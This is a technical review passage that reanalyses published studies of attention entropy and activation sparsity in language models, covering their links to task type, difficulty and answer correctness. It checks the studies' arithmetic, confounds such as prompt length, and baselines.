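The reported entropies are too large for the printed prompts. The longer of the two printed mathematics prompts has about 15 tokens, or 17 with the markers BERT adds. BERT's average of 217.35 requires at least one prompt of 55 or more tokens with natural logarithms, or 41 or more with base 2. Phi-1's average of 231.94 requires at least one of 71 or more with natural logarithms, or 54 or more with base 2. BERT's value is about 6 times the maximum for the printed prompts, and Phi-1's is about 12 times (own arithmetic).

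Either the actual prompts were longer than the printed ones, or the code differs from the formula. One plausible difference is that the code sums over the heads instead of averaging over them. The paper cites Transformers, a software library from Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the library returns one array of attention weights per layer, containing all the heads. Code that computes the entropy of each whole array and then averages over layers would leave out the division by H.

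This error would bring every mathematics value within its limit. BERT has 12 heads per layer, so its maximum for the printed prompts would rise from 35.6 to 427, about twice the reported value. The error would also explain why average entropy rises with the number of heads per layer among the decoders. GPT-2 has 12 heads and an average entropy of 51, BLOOM-560M and Qwen-1.5-0.5B have 16 heads and averages of 62 and 69, and Phi-1 and StableLM-3B have 32 heads and averages of 99 and 106 (own comparison, using the models' standard configurations). Five models are too few to confirm this explanation, especially as the models with more heads are also mostly larger. Checking the code and the full prompts would show whether the error occurred. Either way, the formula adds up the query tokens, so prompt length still affects the result.

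### Counting models and prompts

According to Moghadasi and Ghaderi's text, mathematics accounts for six of the ten highest entropy values, but their table lists only five, and the one for GPT-2 is missing. The other five models' mathematics values and the category average imply that GPT-2's is 124.55, below the tenth-highest value of 130.91 (own arithmetic). The table therefore confirms that mathematics has the highest entropy in five of the models, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of GPT-2.

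With GPT-2's value filled in, the six models' mathematics values have a standard deviation of 46.66, the same figure the paper gives after its "±" sign (own calculation). That figure therefore measures how much the models differ from each other, not how much the result would vary with other mathematics prompts. Adding more models would not reveal that variation, because they would all receive the same two prompts.

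Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that having two samples per combination of task and model is a limitation. For comparison, Bouwens's *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* used 215 prompts in 16 categories, about 13 per category (my calculation), to study where four models represent the type of task.

### Encoder against decoders

BERT's average entropy is 125.58, which is 1.62 times the decoders' average of 77.47. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that BERT spreads its attention more widely because encoding requires a full understanding of the context.

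The causal mask alone could produce this gap, because it lowers the decoders' maximum score. Averaged over the 24 printed prompts, an encoder's maximum is 1.59 times a decoder's for the same tokens. BERT's two extra markers raise the ratio to 2.30 (own arithmetic). BERT could therefore score higher than the decoders even if its heads were slightly more focused relative to what the mask allows.

BERT is also the only encoder in the study. It differs from the other five models in its training data, age, tokenizer and training objective as well as in its mask, so the comparison can't show which of these differences matters. If the label "encoder" were assigned to one of the six models at random, it would fall on the model with the highest entropy one time in six (own arithmetic). The paper calls several differences between the architectures significant but reports no statistical test.

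### Sparsity and scale

The evidence is weaker for sparsity, because BLOOM, one of the decoders, contradicts the claim with an average of 0.0358, slightly below BERT's 0.0390. StableLM has the highest average, at 0.6161, so the decoders differ far more from each other than their average differs from BERT. Sparsity varies much less by task, with category averages between 0.223 and 0.251.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi define sparsity as the share of a layer's activations with an absolute value below 0.01, and they report the layer with the highest share. A fixed threshold like this mostly measures scale (see the section on activation sparsity). If activations followed a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, a standard deviation of 0.2 would put 4% of them below the threshold, as in BERT, and one of 0.0115 would put 62% below it, as in StableLM (own arithmetic). A difference in scale could therefore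 explain the whole gap between these two models.

Taking the maximum sparsity over layers makes this problem worse, because it selects the layer with the smallest values. Hugging Face's library can return the token embeddings, which the model has not yet processed, as the first hidden state. Hidden states tend to grow with depth in many models, so if the code included the embeddings, the maximum would likely occur there. The reported sparsity could then depend only on the scale of a model's embeddings and on which tokens are in the prompt.

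The ranking of the models fits this explanation. BERT and BLOOM, which have the lowest sparsity, normalize their embeddings before the first layer, and the other four models don't. Sparsity values for each layer would show whether the maximum came from the embeddings.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi also infer from StableLM's sparsity that selective activation could reduce computation by up to 60%. But the sparsity figure, 0.6161, comes from the layer with the highest share of small entries, and other layers may have far fewer. Hardware also can't skip a calculation just because an entry in the hidden state is small, since the next block normalizes the whole vector before using it. They did not set these entries to zero to test whether the model still worked.

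### Final activation

The paper describes final activation as the "mean activation magnitude" of the last hidden layer, but its formula averages the signed values. Positive and negative entries cancel out, so the vectors (5, −5) and (0.1, −0.1) both average zero. Moghadasi and Ghaderi call Phi-1's average of 0.0009 a sign of successful optimization, suggesting that its activations are weak, but large activations that cancel out could give the same average.

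The same problem affects their ranking of "top performers". GPT-2 takes all ten places, with values between 0.31 and 0.37, because its entries have the highest positive average. BLOOM comes last, although its average of −1.84 is much further from zero. Including BLOOM also changes the average for decoders as a group from +0.065 to −0.315 (own arithmetic).

Even the signed average may depend little on the prompt. Many models end with a normalization layer that subtracts the mean from each vector and then applies learned constants. If the average is taken after this layer, it would be exactly zero without those constants.

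### Choosing a model

Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend encoders such as BERT for document classification and information retrieval, based on BERT's high entropy and low sparsity. They also suggest giving more attention computation to mathematical tasks and scheduling work according to three levels of complexity.

The study did not measure performance, so its results cannot support this advice. Moghadasi and Ghaderi list the focus on activations "rather than performance outcomes" as a limitation and leave the link with performance to future work, yet their discussion credits BLOOM with high performance. The advice about encoders may well be right, but the evidence for it has to come from other studies. For instance, *Seq vs Seq* (2025) reports that an encoder with 400 million parameters outperformed a decoder with 1 billion on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows logically from another.

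The three complexity levels also don't match the paper's own figures. Technical code has an entropy of 94.11 but is in the group above 100, and factual questions have an entropy of 62.46 but are in the group below 60. Three of the twelve categories have no level.

*Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) computes attention entropy separately for each query token and averages it over the first ten generated tokens for fifty texts in each task category. It also measures what share of the attention scores a model needs to keep 95% of its performance. The two measures have a correlation of 0.85 across categories. This supports using entropy to estimate how many attention scores a task needs, but it doesn't show which model would do the task best.

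### The smallest useful reanalyses

The study must already have produced the data needed to test the claim about mathematics. The equation "Solve: 2x + 7 = 19" has about eight tokens, as do the prompts about a robot story, a Python function, feeling sad and graduating. If length explains the result, the equation should have about the same entropy as these four prompts, and in a decoder the longer train problem should have about 2.6 times the equation's entropy (own arithmetic). If the equation has much higher entropy than the other four prompts in most models, length can't be the whole explanation.

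Once it is clear how the code treats attention heads, dividing each of the 144 values by the maximum for its prompt would extend this test to every category. A convincing result would still need more prompts, matched in length. Brandl and colleagues did similar matching when they compared entropy between two reading tasks, making each sentence length equally common in both.

For sparsity, the quickest check is to leave out the embeddings, set the threshold at a fixed fraction of each vector's root mean square, and report every layer. If this removes the gap between BERT and the sparser decoders, the original difference came from scale or from the embeddings. If BERT is still less sparse than most of the decoders, the claim needs to be tested on more encoders. *Seq vs Seq* provides pairs of encoders and decoders trained with the same recipe, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. If the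 decoder were sparser in each of six such pairs, the two-sided p-value would be 0.03 (own arithmetic). The same pairs could test the difference in entropy, most fairly at the last token of a text, where both kinds of model can attend to every token.

Testing the advice on model selection requires new measurements of how well the models perform the tasks. The smallest test would check one recommendation, such as using high-entropy, low-sparsity models for document classification, by comparing those models' accuracy with that of others of similar size. To test the claimed 60% saving, a researcher could set StableLM's entries below 0.01 to zero in every layer and measure its accuracy before and after. A large drop would refute the claim. If accuracy changed little, the saving would still depend on how many entries fell below the threshold in each layer and whether the hardware could skip them.

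## Testing whether sparsity tracks task difficulty

The six-model comparison did not measure how hard its prompts were. Jin and colleagues tested whether a model's last hidden state becomes sparser as the task gets harder, using problems already graded for difficulty and tasks that they made harder in steps. They report that it does in every setting they tried. Because the claim is that sparsity tracks difficulty, it matters how closely the two are related and whether something else that changes with difficulty could explain the relation.

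Jin and colleagues describe difficulty as out-of-distribution (OOD) shift, or distance from what the model learned in training. This nearly equates difficulty with unfamiliarity, although a hard problem can be familiar because it is famous, and odd wording can make an easy question unfamiliar.

### Four kinds of difficulty

The measured vector is the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the input. The table lists the four ways of varying difficulty.

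| Kind of difficulty | What changes | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics level | Five levels of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.2-3B, Llama3.1-8B | Top-10% energy rises with level, and the average absolute entry falls |
| Answer options | 10, 15 or 20 options for the same question | Qwen2.5-3B and four others | All five measures become sparser in nearly all of 14 subjects |
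| Knowledge conflict | A true or a false statement before the question | Qwen2.5-3B and others, up to 70 billion parameters | Top-5% energy rises by 0.011 and Hoyer sparsity by 0.038 in Qwen2.5-3B |
| Context length | Background text of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens before the same question | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.2-1B | The final layers become sparser, and the middle layers hardly change |

Jin and colleagues created the extra answer options by altering existing wrong ones, for instance flipping a sign or changing a unit. In one of their knowledge conflicts, the false statement is that an equation equates "9" expressions instead of "two".

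The knowledge-conflict differences have p-values below 2 × 10⁻²⁹, but they may still be small. With 10,000 pairs of prompts, a p-value that low requires an average difference of only 0.11 standard deviations. At that size, the conflicting prompt would have the sparser state in about 54% of pairs (own arithmetic, assuming a normal distribution).

### How strong the relation is

For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, Jin and colleagues report that accuracy has a correlation of −0.915 with Top-10% energy and 0.897 with the average absolute entry. These must be correlations between group averages, because a single answer is either right or wrong, and a normally distributed score can't have a correlation above 0.80 with a right-or-wrong outcome (own arithmetic). The natural groups are the five difficulty levels.

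With five points, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 in absolute value to reach p < 0.05. The two reported correlations give p-values of about 0.03 and 0.04 (own calculation). Any other property that rises steadily from level 1 to level 5, possibly including problem length, could correlate with accuracy just as strongly.

Averaging also hides how much individual problems vary. If sparsity and difficulty correlated at 0.27 across individual problems, averaging 100 problems at each of five difficulty levels would typically raise the correlation to about 0.94 (own arithmetic). Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the effect can be weak or noisy for single examples and becomes stable only after averaging.

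Their results on DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems with difficulty scores, are noisy. Each value below is the correlation between problem difficulty and sparsity.

| Model and layer | Average absolute entry | Top-5% energy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, last layer | −0.08 | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, last layer | −0.38 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 8 | 0.03 | −0.07 | 0.05 |

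In the last layer, all the correlations have the sign expected if harder problems produce sparser states. But difficulty accounts for only 1.7% of the variance in Top-5% energy in the 3B model and 7% in the 1.5B model. Using Top-5% energy to guess which of two problems is harder would give the right answer about 54% of the time with the 3B model and 59% with the 1.5B model (own arithmetic, assuming normal distributions). The strongest correlation, −0.38, is with the average absolute entry, which also depends on the vector's scale.

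### The toy transformer

Jin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a set of artificial facts to test whether the pattern appears without instruction tuning. Each fact links two entities by a relation, as in "Q1 P5 Q2", and the model must predict the second entity. Some facts follow from others by rules. For example, if relation 1 links x to y and relation 2 links y to z, then relation 3 links x to z.

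The experiment used three sets of facts: those in the training data, those that follow by long rules, and those that follow by short rules. The long-rule facts are labelled in-distribution in the main text, but the appendix lists both they and the short-rule facts as out-of-distribution. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 32 layers and hidden states of 2,048 entries, after 2,500 training steps. The last column gives the values for Gaussian noise of the same width with a root mean square of 1 (own arithmetic).

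| | Memorized | In-distribution | Hard | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81% | 63% | 38% | – |
| Top-5% energy | 29.60% | 29.75% | 30.11% | 27.9% |
| Top-10% energy | 45.67% | 45.86% | 46.22% | 43.9% |
| Effective rank | 0.463 | 0.461 | 0.457 | 0.482 |
| Sum of absolute entries | 1,616 | 1,614 | 1,611 | 1,634 |

Accuracy falls by 43 percentage points from the memorized to the hard facts, while Top-5% energy rises by 0.51 points. That is less than the standard deviation of Top-5% energy across random Gaussian vectors of this width, which is 0.85 points (own arithmetic). The rise is tiny but may still be real, because averages over many facts are much more precise than single values.

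The sums of absolute entries are within 2% of the noise value, which suggests that the software returned the state after the final normalization. If so, the sum mostly reflects how concentrated the vector is, and the scale problem described earlier is small in this experiment.

Jin and colleagues conclude that the pattern emerges only in a large, sufficiently trained model, because all three sets are in the expected order only in the largest one. However, the hard facts have the highest Top-5% energy in every model and at every checkpoint they list. Even in the smallest model, the value is 26.26% for the hard facts and 26.11% and 26.03% for the other two sets. Only the order of those other two sets is specific to the largest model.

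The hard facts follow by rules of only one or two steps, whereas the facts in the middle set need at least three. Jin and colleagues explain that the hard facts are difficult because short rules are easy to satisfy, so a question often has several valid answers that compete. In this experiment, then, the sparsest states occur with ambiguous questions rather than with longer reasoning.

### Familiarity and the course of training

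Sparsity also changes during training. In the largest toy model, the sum of absolute entries fell sharply to about 1,587 in roughly the first 500 steps and later rose to about 1,619, while top-5% energy rose first and then fell. Jin and colleagues interpret the first phase as the model selecting useful features and the second as consolidation, in which the model spreads information over more entries.

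They attribute this to familiarity, calling a dense state a "learned privilege of data familiarity". On this account, the model has built up broad representations for the kinds of input it has mastered, but it can't use them on unfamiliar input and falls back on a sparse state.

The order of the three sets in the largest toy model and the second phase of training both fit this account. The first phase fits less well, because the states are relatively dense at the start, when every fact is unfamiliar, and become sparser as the model begins to learn. Familiarity might still explain differences between inputs in a trained model, but sparsity can't be every network's default response to unfamiliar inputs.

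Sparsity also differs as much between checkpoints as between easy and hard facts. Memorized facts had a Top-5% energy of 30.28% after 1,500 steps, higher than the 30.11% for hard facts after 2,500 steps. A given level of sparsity therefore does not correspond to a fixed level of difficulty, even in one architecture trained on one kind of data.

Jin and colleagues support the two phases with a theorem about a simplified model. Let N be the average absolute entry over all training examples, slightly smoothed so that it has a derivative. Its rate of change is

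dN/dt = −D − C + R

Here C is the shrinkage caused by weight decay, a training rule that pulls weights towards zero. D is the effect of the loss gradient, and R is everything else. C is close to λN, where λ is the strength of the weight decay. If the combined size of D and R is at most B, N must fall whenever it is above roughly B/λ. Later, N rises if enough examples remain hard and their gradients push the active entries outwards strongly enough to overcome the decay. The theorem assumes this push and does not derive it.

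This explanation doesn't match the experiment, because Jin and colleagues trained the toy models without weight decay. With λ at zero, the threshold B/λ is infinite, so the theorem doesn't explain the initial fall. Normalizing the hidden state would also cancel any shrinkage that affected all entries equally.

Even with weight decay, the theorem would give limited support to the familiarity account. In the second phase, N grows because of examples to which the model still gives too little probability, whereas in the familiarity account, dense states come from examples the model has mastered. The theorem also describes how an average over the training set changes over time, not how an easy prompt differs from a hard one in a finished model.

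### Difficulty, unfamiliarity, length or uncertainty

At least four things could explain the sparser states: a harder task, less familiar input, a longer prompt, or a less certain next-token prediction. The table shows which of these change in each experiment. Entries marked "probably" are judgements that the published measurements don't settle.

| Comparison | Harder | Less familiar | Longer prompt | Less certain next token |
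|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 to level 5 mathematics | yes | probably | not controlled | unclear |
| 10 to 20 answer options | yes | probably | yes | probably |
| True to false context | yes | yes | hardly | probably |
| 8,000 to 64,000 tokens | yes | probably | yes | probably |
| Related sentence to random word | unclear | yes | no, shorter | probably |
| Memorized to hard toy facts | yes | yes | hardly | yes |

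Prompt length is a serious confound in two of the four main settings. Adding ten answer options lengthens the prompt and introduces option letters that few multiple-choice questions use, although Jin and colleagues say that adding options avoids "confounding textual variation" because the question stays the same. The longer contexts also contain more tokens by design. Jin and colleagues report no control with prompts of equal length in the main text or the appendices.

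A fair test of answer options would give every question 20 options. Ten of them would be obviously wrong in the easy condition and plausible in the hard condition, with the same number of tokens in both. For long contexts, researchers could fix the total length and vary the difficulty of the question, as in the matched design described earlier.

Length can't be the whole explanation, though. In a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, Jin and colleagues asked what colour mangoes are on the inside after one of four kinds of context. The examples and the average Top-5% energies were:

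| Context | Example | Top-5% energy |
|---|---|---|
| Related | "On the inside, bananas are white." | 57.2% |
| Irrelevant | "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | 58.2% |
| Counterfactual | "On the inside, bananas are green." | 59.8% |
| Random | "Promotion" | 76.0% |

The related and counterfactual examples differ by one word, so length can hardly explain the 2.6-point difference. The random context in this example is only one word long and produces by far the sparsest state.

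These results also count against task difficulty as the main cause. A stray word shouldn't make a question about the colour of a mango much harder, and a false statement about a similar fruit seems more likely to mislead the model. If sparsity tracked difficulty, the counterfactual context should have the highest value. Unfamiliarity explains the order better, since "Promotion" followed by a question about mangoes is odd text. Knowing the model's accuracy in each context would strengthen this argument.

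Uncertainty about the next token is harder to rule out. A model computes its prediction directly from the last hidden state, so a change in that vector may reflect the shape of the predicted distribution rather than the amount of reasoning behind it. The entropy of the prediction is 2.30 nats with 10 equally likely options and 3.00 with 20 (own arithmetic). The hard toy facts have several valid answers. The related sentence about bananas suggests that a colour should come next, but the random word does not.

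A model that can't make much use of its input may fall back on a general-purpose prediction, based mainly on which tokens are common. If the hidden state behind that prediction has a few large entries, then unfamiliar, ambiguous and difficult prompts would all look sparser for the same reason. Researchers could test this by checking whether hidden states are more similar across hard prompts than across easy ones.

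Some prompts would separate uncertainty from the other explanations. "My favourite colour is" is short, easy and familiar but has many good continuations, while "The capital of France is" has one. If the first prompt consistently gave a sparser state than the second across many such pairs, uncertainty alone would be enough to produce the effect. A hard yes-or-no question that the model answers correctly with high confidence would show whether difficulty matters without uncertainty.

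The mathematics results need particular care because models usually write out a solution before giving the answer. The model's hidden state at the end of the problem mainly determines the first word of that solution, which might be "Let" or "To" whether the problem is easy or hard. Measuring just before the final answer would also be informative, but the texts differ in length by that point.

The existing DeepMath measurements may be enough for a first check. The run that gives each problem's hidden state can also give its number of tokens, the entropy of the next-token prediction and the average surprisal of the problem's text. Regressing sparsity on these three quantities and the difficulty score would show how much of the correlation with difficulty (0.13 or 0.27) remains. If none remains, sparsity is an indirect measure of length, uncertainty or unfamiliarity. Any remaining correlation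 would make the difficulty explanation more plausible, although difficulty scores can also reflect topic.

### Middle layers and other measures

Jin and colleagues chose the last layer because the relation was clearest there. In layer 8 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlations are weak and have the opposite signs, so harder problems have slightly denser states. According to Jin and colleagues, the difference in density between unfamiliar and familiar inputs appears only at the end of the network.

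That would be expected if the effect came from the prediction, which takes shape in the last layers. It would be more surprising if sparsity reflected unfamiliarity in general, because other layers can also carry information about how unfamiliar an input is. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo et al., 2025) reports that the intermediate layers of pretrained models can encode rich signals for detecting distribution shift. This doesn't mean that those layers become sparser or denser, but a layer with no sparsity effect may still respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

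*At the Edge of Understanding* examines the features found by sparse autoencoders and reports that out-of-distribution inputs, such as typos and jailbreak prompts, make language models use more concepts, many of them spurious. This would contradict the claim that unfamiliar inputs give sparser representations if "sparser" meant that a model uses fewer features.

Both findings can be true because they are based on different coordinates. A vector can have most of its energy in a few entries and still take many autoencoder features to describe. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text may also need more features for an unusual state because no single feature fits it. But the disagreement undermines Jin and colleagues' interpretation of their result, that harder prompts make the model rely on a more concentrated set of features. Large entries in a hidden state are not necessarily features, and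 can include the near-constant massive activations described earlier.

Szatkowski and colleagues' results also go against this pattern, since critical sparsity tended to be higher on tasks with higher accuracy. Their results concern MLP activations, so they don't refute a finding about the last hidden state, but they mean that "harder tasks are sparser" is not a general rule about language models.

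### Choosing examples by sparsity

Jin and colleagues also used this relation to choose the worked examples in a prompt. Their method, Sparsity-Guided Curriculum In-Context Learning (SG-ICL), uses sparsity to match the difficulty of the examples to that of the question. With SG-ICL, Qwen2.5-7B reached 76.60% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 75.20% with Auto-CoT, an established method that generates worked examples automatically.

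SG-ICL answered 383 of the 500 problems correctly and Auto-CoT answered 376, a difference of 1.4 percentage points. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the difference would have a standard error of 2.7 points if the two results were independent. A paired test is more precise because both methods answered the same problems, but the difference would be significant at the 5% level only if the methods disagreed on at most 9 problems, for example with SG-ICL alone correct on 8 and Auto-CoT alone correct on 1. If they disagreed on 50, the standard error would be about 1.4 points, as large as the difference (own arithmetic). The number of disagreements is easy to count from the saved answers.

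A selection method also has to score individual examples, and the relation between sparsity and difficulty is weakest at that level. The DeepMath correlations for the two smaller models imply that comparing two problems by Top-5% energy identifies the harder one only 54% to 59% of the time, so matching by sparsity would often pair a question with examples of very different difficulty. The relation could be stronger in the 7B model that SG-ICL used.

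A larger and clearly significant gain would support SG-ICL as a method, but it wouldn't show what sparsity measures. Examples chosen by sparsity may resemble the question in length, topic or style, and any of these could help the model. The most informative comparison would keep the same selection procedure and replace only the sparsity score with problem length, next-token entropy or the problems' difficulty labels. If sparsity did better than length and entropy, and about as well as the labels, it would be a useful estimate of difficulty for problems without labels.

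## Testing whether attention entropy predicts correct answers and reading difficulty

The link between sparsity and difficulty was too weak to predict much about a single problem. Researchers have used attention entropy to make more specific predictions, about whether a particular answer is correct or how long people take to read a particular word. Both outcomes can be measured for each answer or word, so these studies can test whether entropy predicts anything that simpler measurements don't.

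### Added predictive value

Signals that are easy to compute already predict many of a language model's errors. Models tend to give lower probabilities to the words of a wrong answer, and questions about rare names tend to be harder. Attention entropy depends on the length of a text and probably on how common its words are, so it could predict some errors even if the spread of attention had nothing to do with those errors.

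A researcher can measure how much a new statistic improves prediction by comparing two regressions. The first predicts the outcome from simple signals, such as length, word frequency and output probability, and the second also includes the new statistic. The comparison must use items that neither regression was fitted to, because extra inputs, such as one entropy per head, almost always improve the fit to the training data.

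The statistic and the baseline need to be scored together as well as separately, to show whether the statistic adds information. For example, output probability and a new score might each have an AUROC of 0.68, meaning that each ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one 68% of the time. Combining them leaves the AUROC at 0.68 if the scores are identical, but raises it to 0.75 if they are independent among the correct answers and among the wrong ones (own arithmetic, assuming normal distributions).

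### Lookback Lens

An earlier detector used the location of attention rather than its spread. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, wanted to catch contextual hallucinations, in which a model has the correct facts in its prompt but still writes something they don't support. For each head and each generated token, they take the average weight per token of the supplied text, A_context, and the average weight per token generated so far, A_new. The lookback ratio is

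A_context / (A_context + A_new)

If 100 context tokens share 0.8 of the attention weight and 20 new tokens share 0.2, the average weight per token is 0.008 for context tokens and 0.010 for new ones, so the ratio is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.010) = 0.44. A head that spreads its weight evenly over all tokens has a ratio of 0.5, regardless of how many tokens of each kind there are (own arithmetic).

Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions about supplied documents. GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages in the responses, and the researchers trained a logistic regression on the ratios of all 1,024 heads to detect them. The table compares the regression with a classifier trained on the hidden states of layer 28.

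| Trained on | Tested on | Lookback ratios | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | New questions | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| Questions | Summaries | 0.853 | 0.836 |
| Summaries | New summaries | 0.888 | 0.833 |
| Summaries | Questions | 0.820 | 0.847 |

Hidden states did better than Lookback Lens when the classifier moved from summaries to questions, although Chuang and colleagues write that Lookback Lens, their method, is consistently better on new tasks. Its advantage is clearer in a harder test that cut the text into windows of eight tokens. In that test, the AUROC of the hidden-state classifier trained on questions fell from 0.973 on new questions to 0.577 on summaries, while that of Lookback Lens fell from 0.871 to 0.661. A high AUROC on the training task can therefore be a poor predictor of performance on another task.

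### Predicting correctness from each head's entropy

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness*, replace the lookback ratio with a measure of how spread out the attention is. For each head, they compute the 2-Rényi entropy at every token and average it over a section of the text, such as the question or the answer. They then predict correctness from these per-head averages using a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes many of the coefficients to zero.

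They tested five models on three question sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts from supplied passages) and MedMCQA (medical multiple choice). They trained each regression on 50,000 labelled answers, although training on about 10,000 gave similar results. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the reference answer. In the table, "same dataset" means new questions from the dataset used for training, and "other datasets" means questions from the remaining datasets.

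| Model | Head Entropy, same dataset | Lookback Lens, same dataset | Head Entropy, other datasets | Lookback Lens, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

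The abstract reports a relative improvement of 8.5% in AUROC on other datasets, which is an absolute difference of 0.06. The absolute difference varies widely between models, from 0.01 in the largest Qwen3 model to about 0.12 in the smallest. Lookback Lens may be at a disadvantage here because its designers built it to check output against a supplied text, which TriviaQA doesn't include.

The regression also works before the model has written anything. Using only the question's tokens, Head Entropy had an average AUROC of 0.74, against 0.63 for a regression on the last layer's hidden states. It did much better on TriviaQA and MedMCQA (0.79 on each) than on HotpotQA (0.60). Ostmeier and colleagues suggest that the signal grows with model size, citing values that reach 0.81 for Qwen3 32B. But they list no HotpotQA accuracy for that model, so its average probably leaves out that dataset. If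 Qwen3 8B scored a typical 0.60 on HotpotQA, its average on the other two was about 0.84, higher than the 32B model's 0.81 (own arithmetic).

### Untrained scores and opposite signs

Scores that need no labelled answers did much worse overall. One of them was LLM-Check (Sriramanan and colleagues, 2024), which turns a similarity map of a model's self-attention into a single number. On MedMCQA with Llama 3.2 3B, it had an AUROC of 0.52, close to guessing. The average probability of the output tokens reached 0.68, and Head Entropy reached 0.72. (The values for Llama 3.1 8B are identical except for Head Entropy's 0.74, so one of the two tables probably contains a copying error.)

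A gap of 0.04 is small, given that the method used 50,000 labels and output probability used none. A fairer baseline would be a regression trained with the same labels on output probability, next-token entropy and length. Adding the head entropies to that regression would show how much they improve its predictions, which Ostmeier and colleagues do not report.

In the trained regressions, higher entropy raises the predicted probability of a correct answer for some heads and lowers it for others. Suppose one head's entropy is 0.3 nats higher on correct answers and another's is 0.3 nats lower. The regression can use both differences, but the two heads' average entropy is the same for correct and wrong answers. A study that reports only the average over all heads can therefore miss a strong signal.

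Two heads can have coefficients with opposite signs without having opposite roles. If both heads' entropies rise with length, a regression may subtract one from the other to remove the shared effect, and the negative coefficient would then act as a length correction. Comparing each head's entropy on correct and wrong answers of the same length would distinguish these possibilities.

### The missing length baseline

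Ostmeier and colleagues don't divide the entropies by ln N, so a single head that spreads its attention evenly could give the regression the text's length. Even so, none of the baselines uses length alone.

The Qwen3 models write between about 200 and 520 tokens of reasoning on average before answering, and they may well write more when a question is too hard for them. As an invented example, suppose the median length is 250 tokens before correct answers and 400 before wrong ones, and the logarithm of length has a standard deviation of 0.6 in each group. Length alone would then predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.71 (own calculation).

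The results fit this explanation. On the datasets used for training, Head Entropy has an advantage over Lookback Lens with the Qwen3 models but not with the Llama models, which answer directly. Lookback ratios use per-token averages, which remove part of the effect of length. But the two model families also differ in other ways, so these results are only a reason to run the baseline.

Length may also predict whether an answer has the right format. The HotpotQA prompt specifies one to five words, but the Llama models' answers averaged 48 tokens. Exact matching would mark a correct answer wrong if it contained extra words, so length could predict which answers are marked wrong without measuring the model's knowledge.

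The MedMCQA results raise a similar suspicion. Qwen3 8B answered only 39% of the questions correctly, while the smaller Llama 3.2 3B answered 43%, yet Head Entropy predicted Qwen's correctness with an AUROC of 0.95. If Qwen had either known the answer or guessed at random among the four options, it would have known about 19% of the answers and guessed another 20% correctly. No score can tell in advance which random guesses will be right, so the AUROC could not have exceeded 0.74 (own arithmetic). Since it was 0.95, many of the errors must not have been random guesses. Some could be confident misconceptions, but others could be answers in the wrong format or responses cut off at a length limit. Reading a sample of the wrong answers would show which kinds of error occurred.

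### The gradient argument

Ostmeier and colleagues also explain why entropy should predict correctness. They argue that training changes high-entropy attention patterns more than low-entropy ones, so the patterns that remain in well-learned material have low entropy. A high-entropy pattern would then suggest that the model is working outside what it learned.

The argument depends on the softmax's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how much each attention weight changes when each score changes. For weights p it is

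J = diag(p) − pp^T

with p_i(1 − p_i) on the diagonal and −p_i p_j elsewhere. Their Appendix G states that the Schatten-2 norm of this matrix, also called the Frobenius norm, "is exactly the 2-Rényi entropy". This is incorrect. The sum of the diagonal entries, or trace, does rise with the 2-Rényi entropy H₂:

tr J = 1 − Σ p_j² = 1 − e^(−H₂)

But the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of all the squared entries:

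‖J‖² = Σ p_j² − 2 Σ p_j³ + (Σ p_j²)²

For uniform attention over n tokens, this equals (n − 1)/n², which falls as n grows beyond 2 (own arithmetic).

| Tokens attended to evenly | 2-Rényi entropy | Trace | Squared Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

The Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm is the relevant measure of the size of training updates. If the gradient at the attention weights has independent random entries with variance 1, this norm equals the average squared length of the gradient at the scores. A head that attends evenly to 100 tokens would therefore get smaller updates than one that divides its attention between two, but the argument depends on the opposite. The Jacobian alone also doesn't determine whether an update raises or lowers entropy.

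Ostmeier and colleagues report that average entropy fell during the training of OLMo2-1B, an open model with published checkpoints, but other explanations also fit, including the one by Varre and colleagues described earlier. Ostmeier and colleagues present their theory as motivation rather than a guarantee, and the AUROC values don't depend on it. But without the theory, there is no particular reason to expect low entropy to indicate a correct answer, and the sign of the relationship differs between heads, which suggests that no such general rule exists.

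### Entropy and reading difficulty

Research on reading starts from Ryu and Lewis's proposal, in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, that diffuse attention is a sign of competing memories. If so, people should take longer to read words with higher attention entropy, at least where the competition causes interference.

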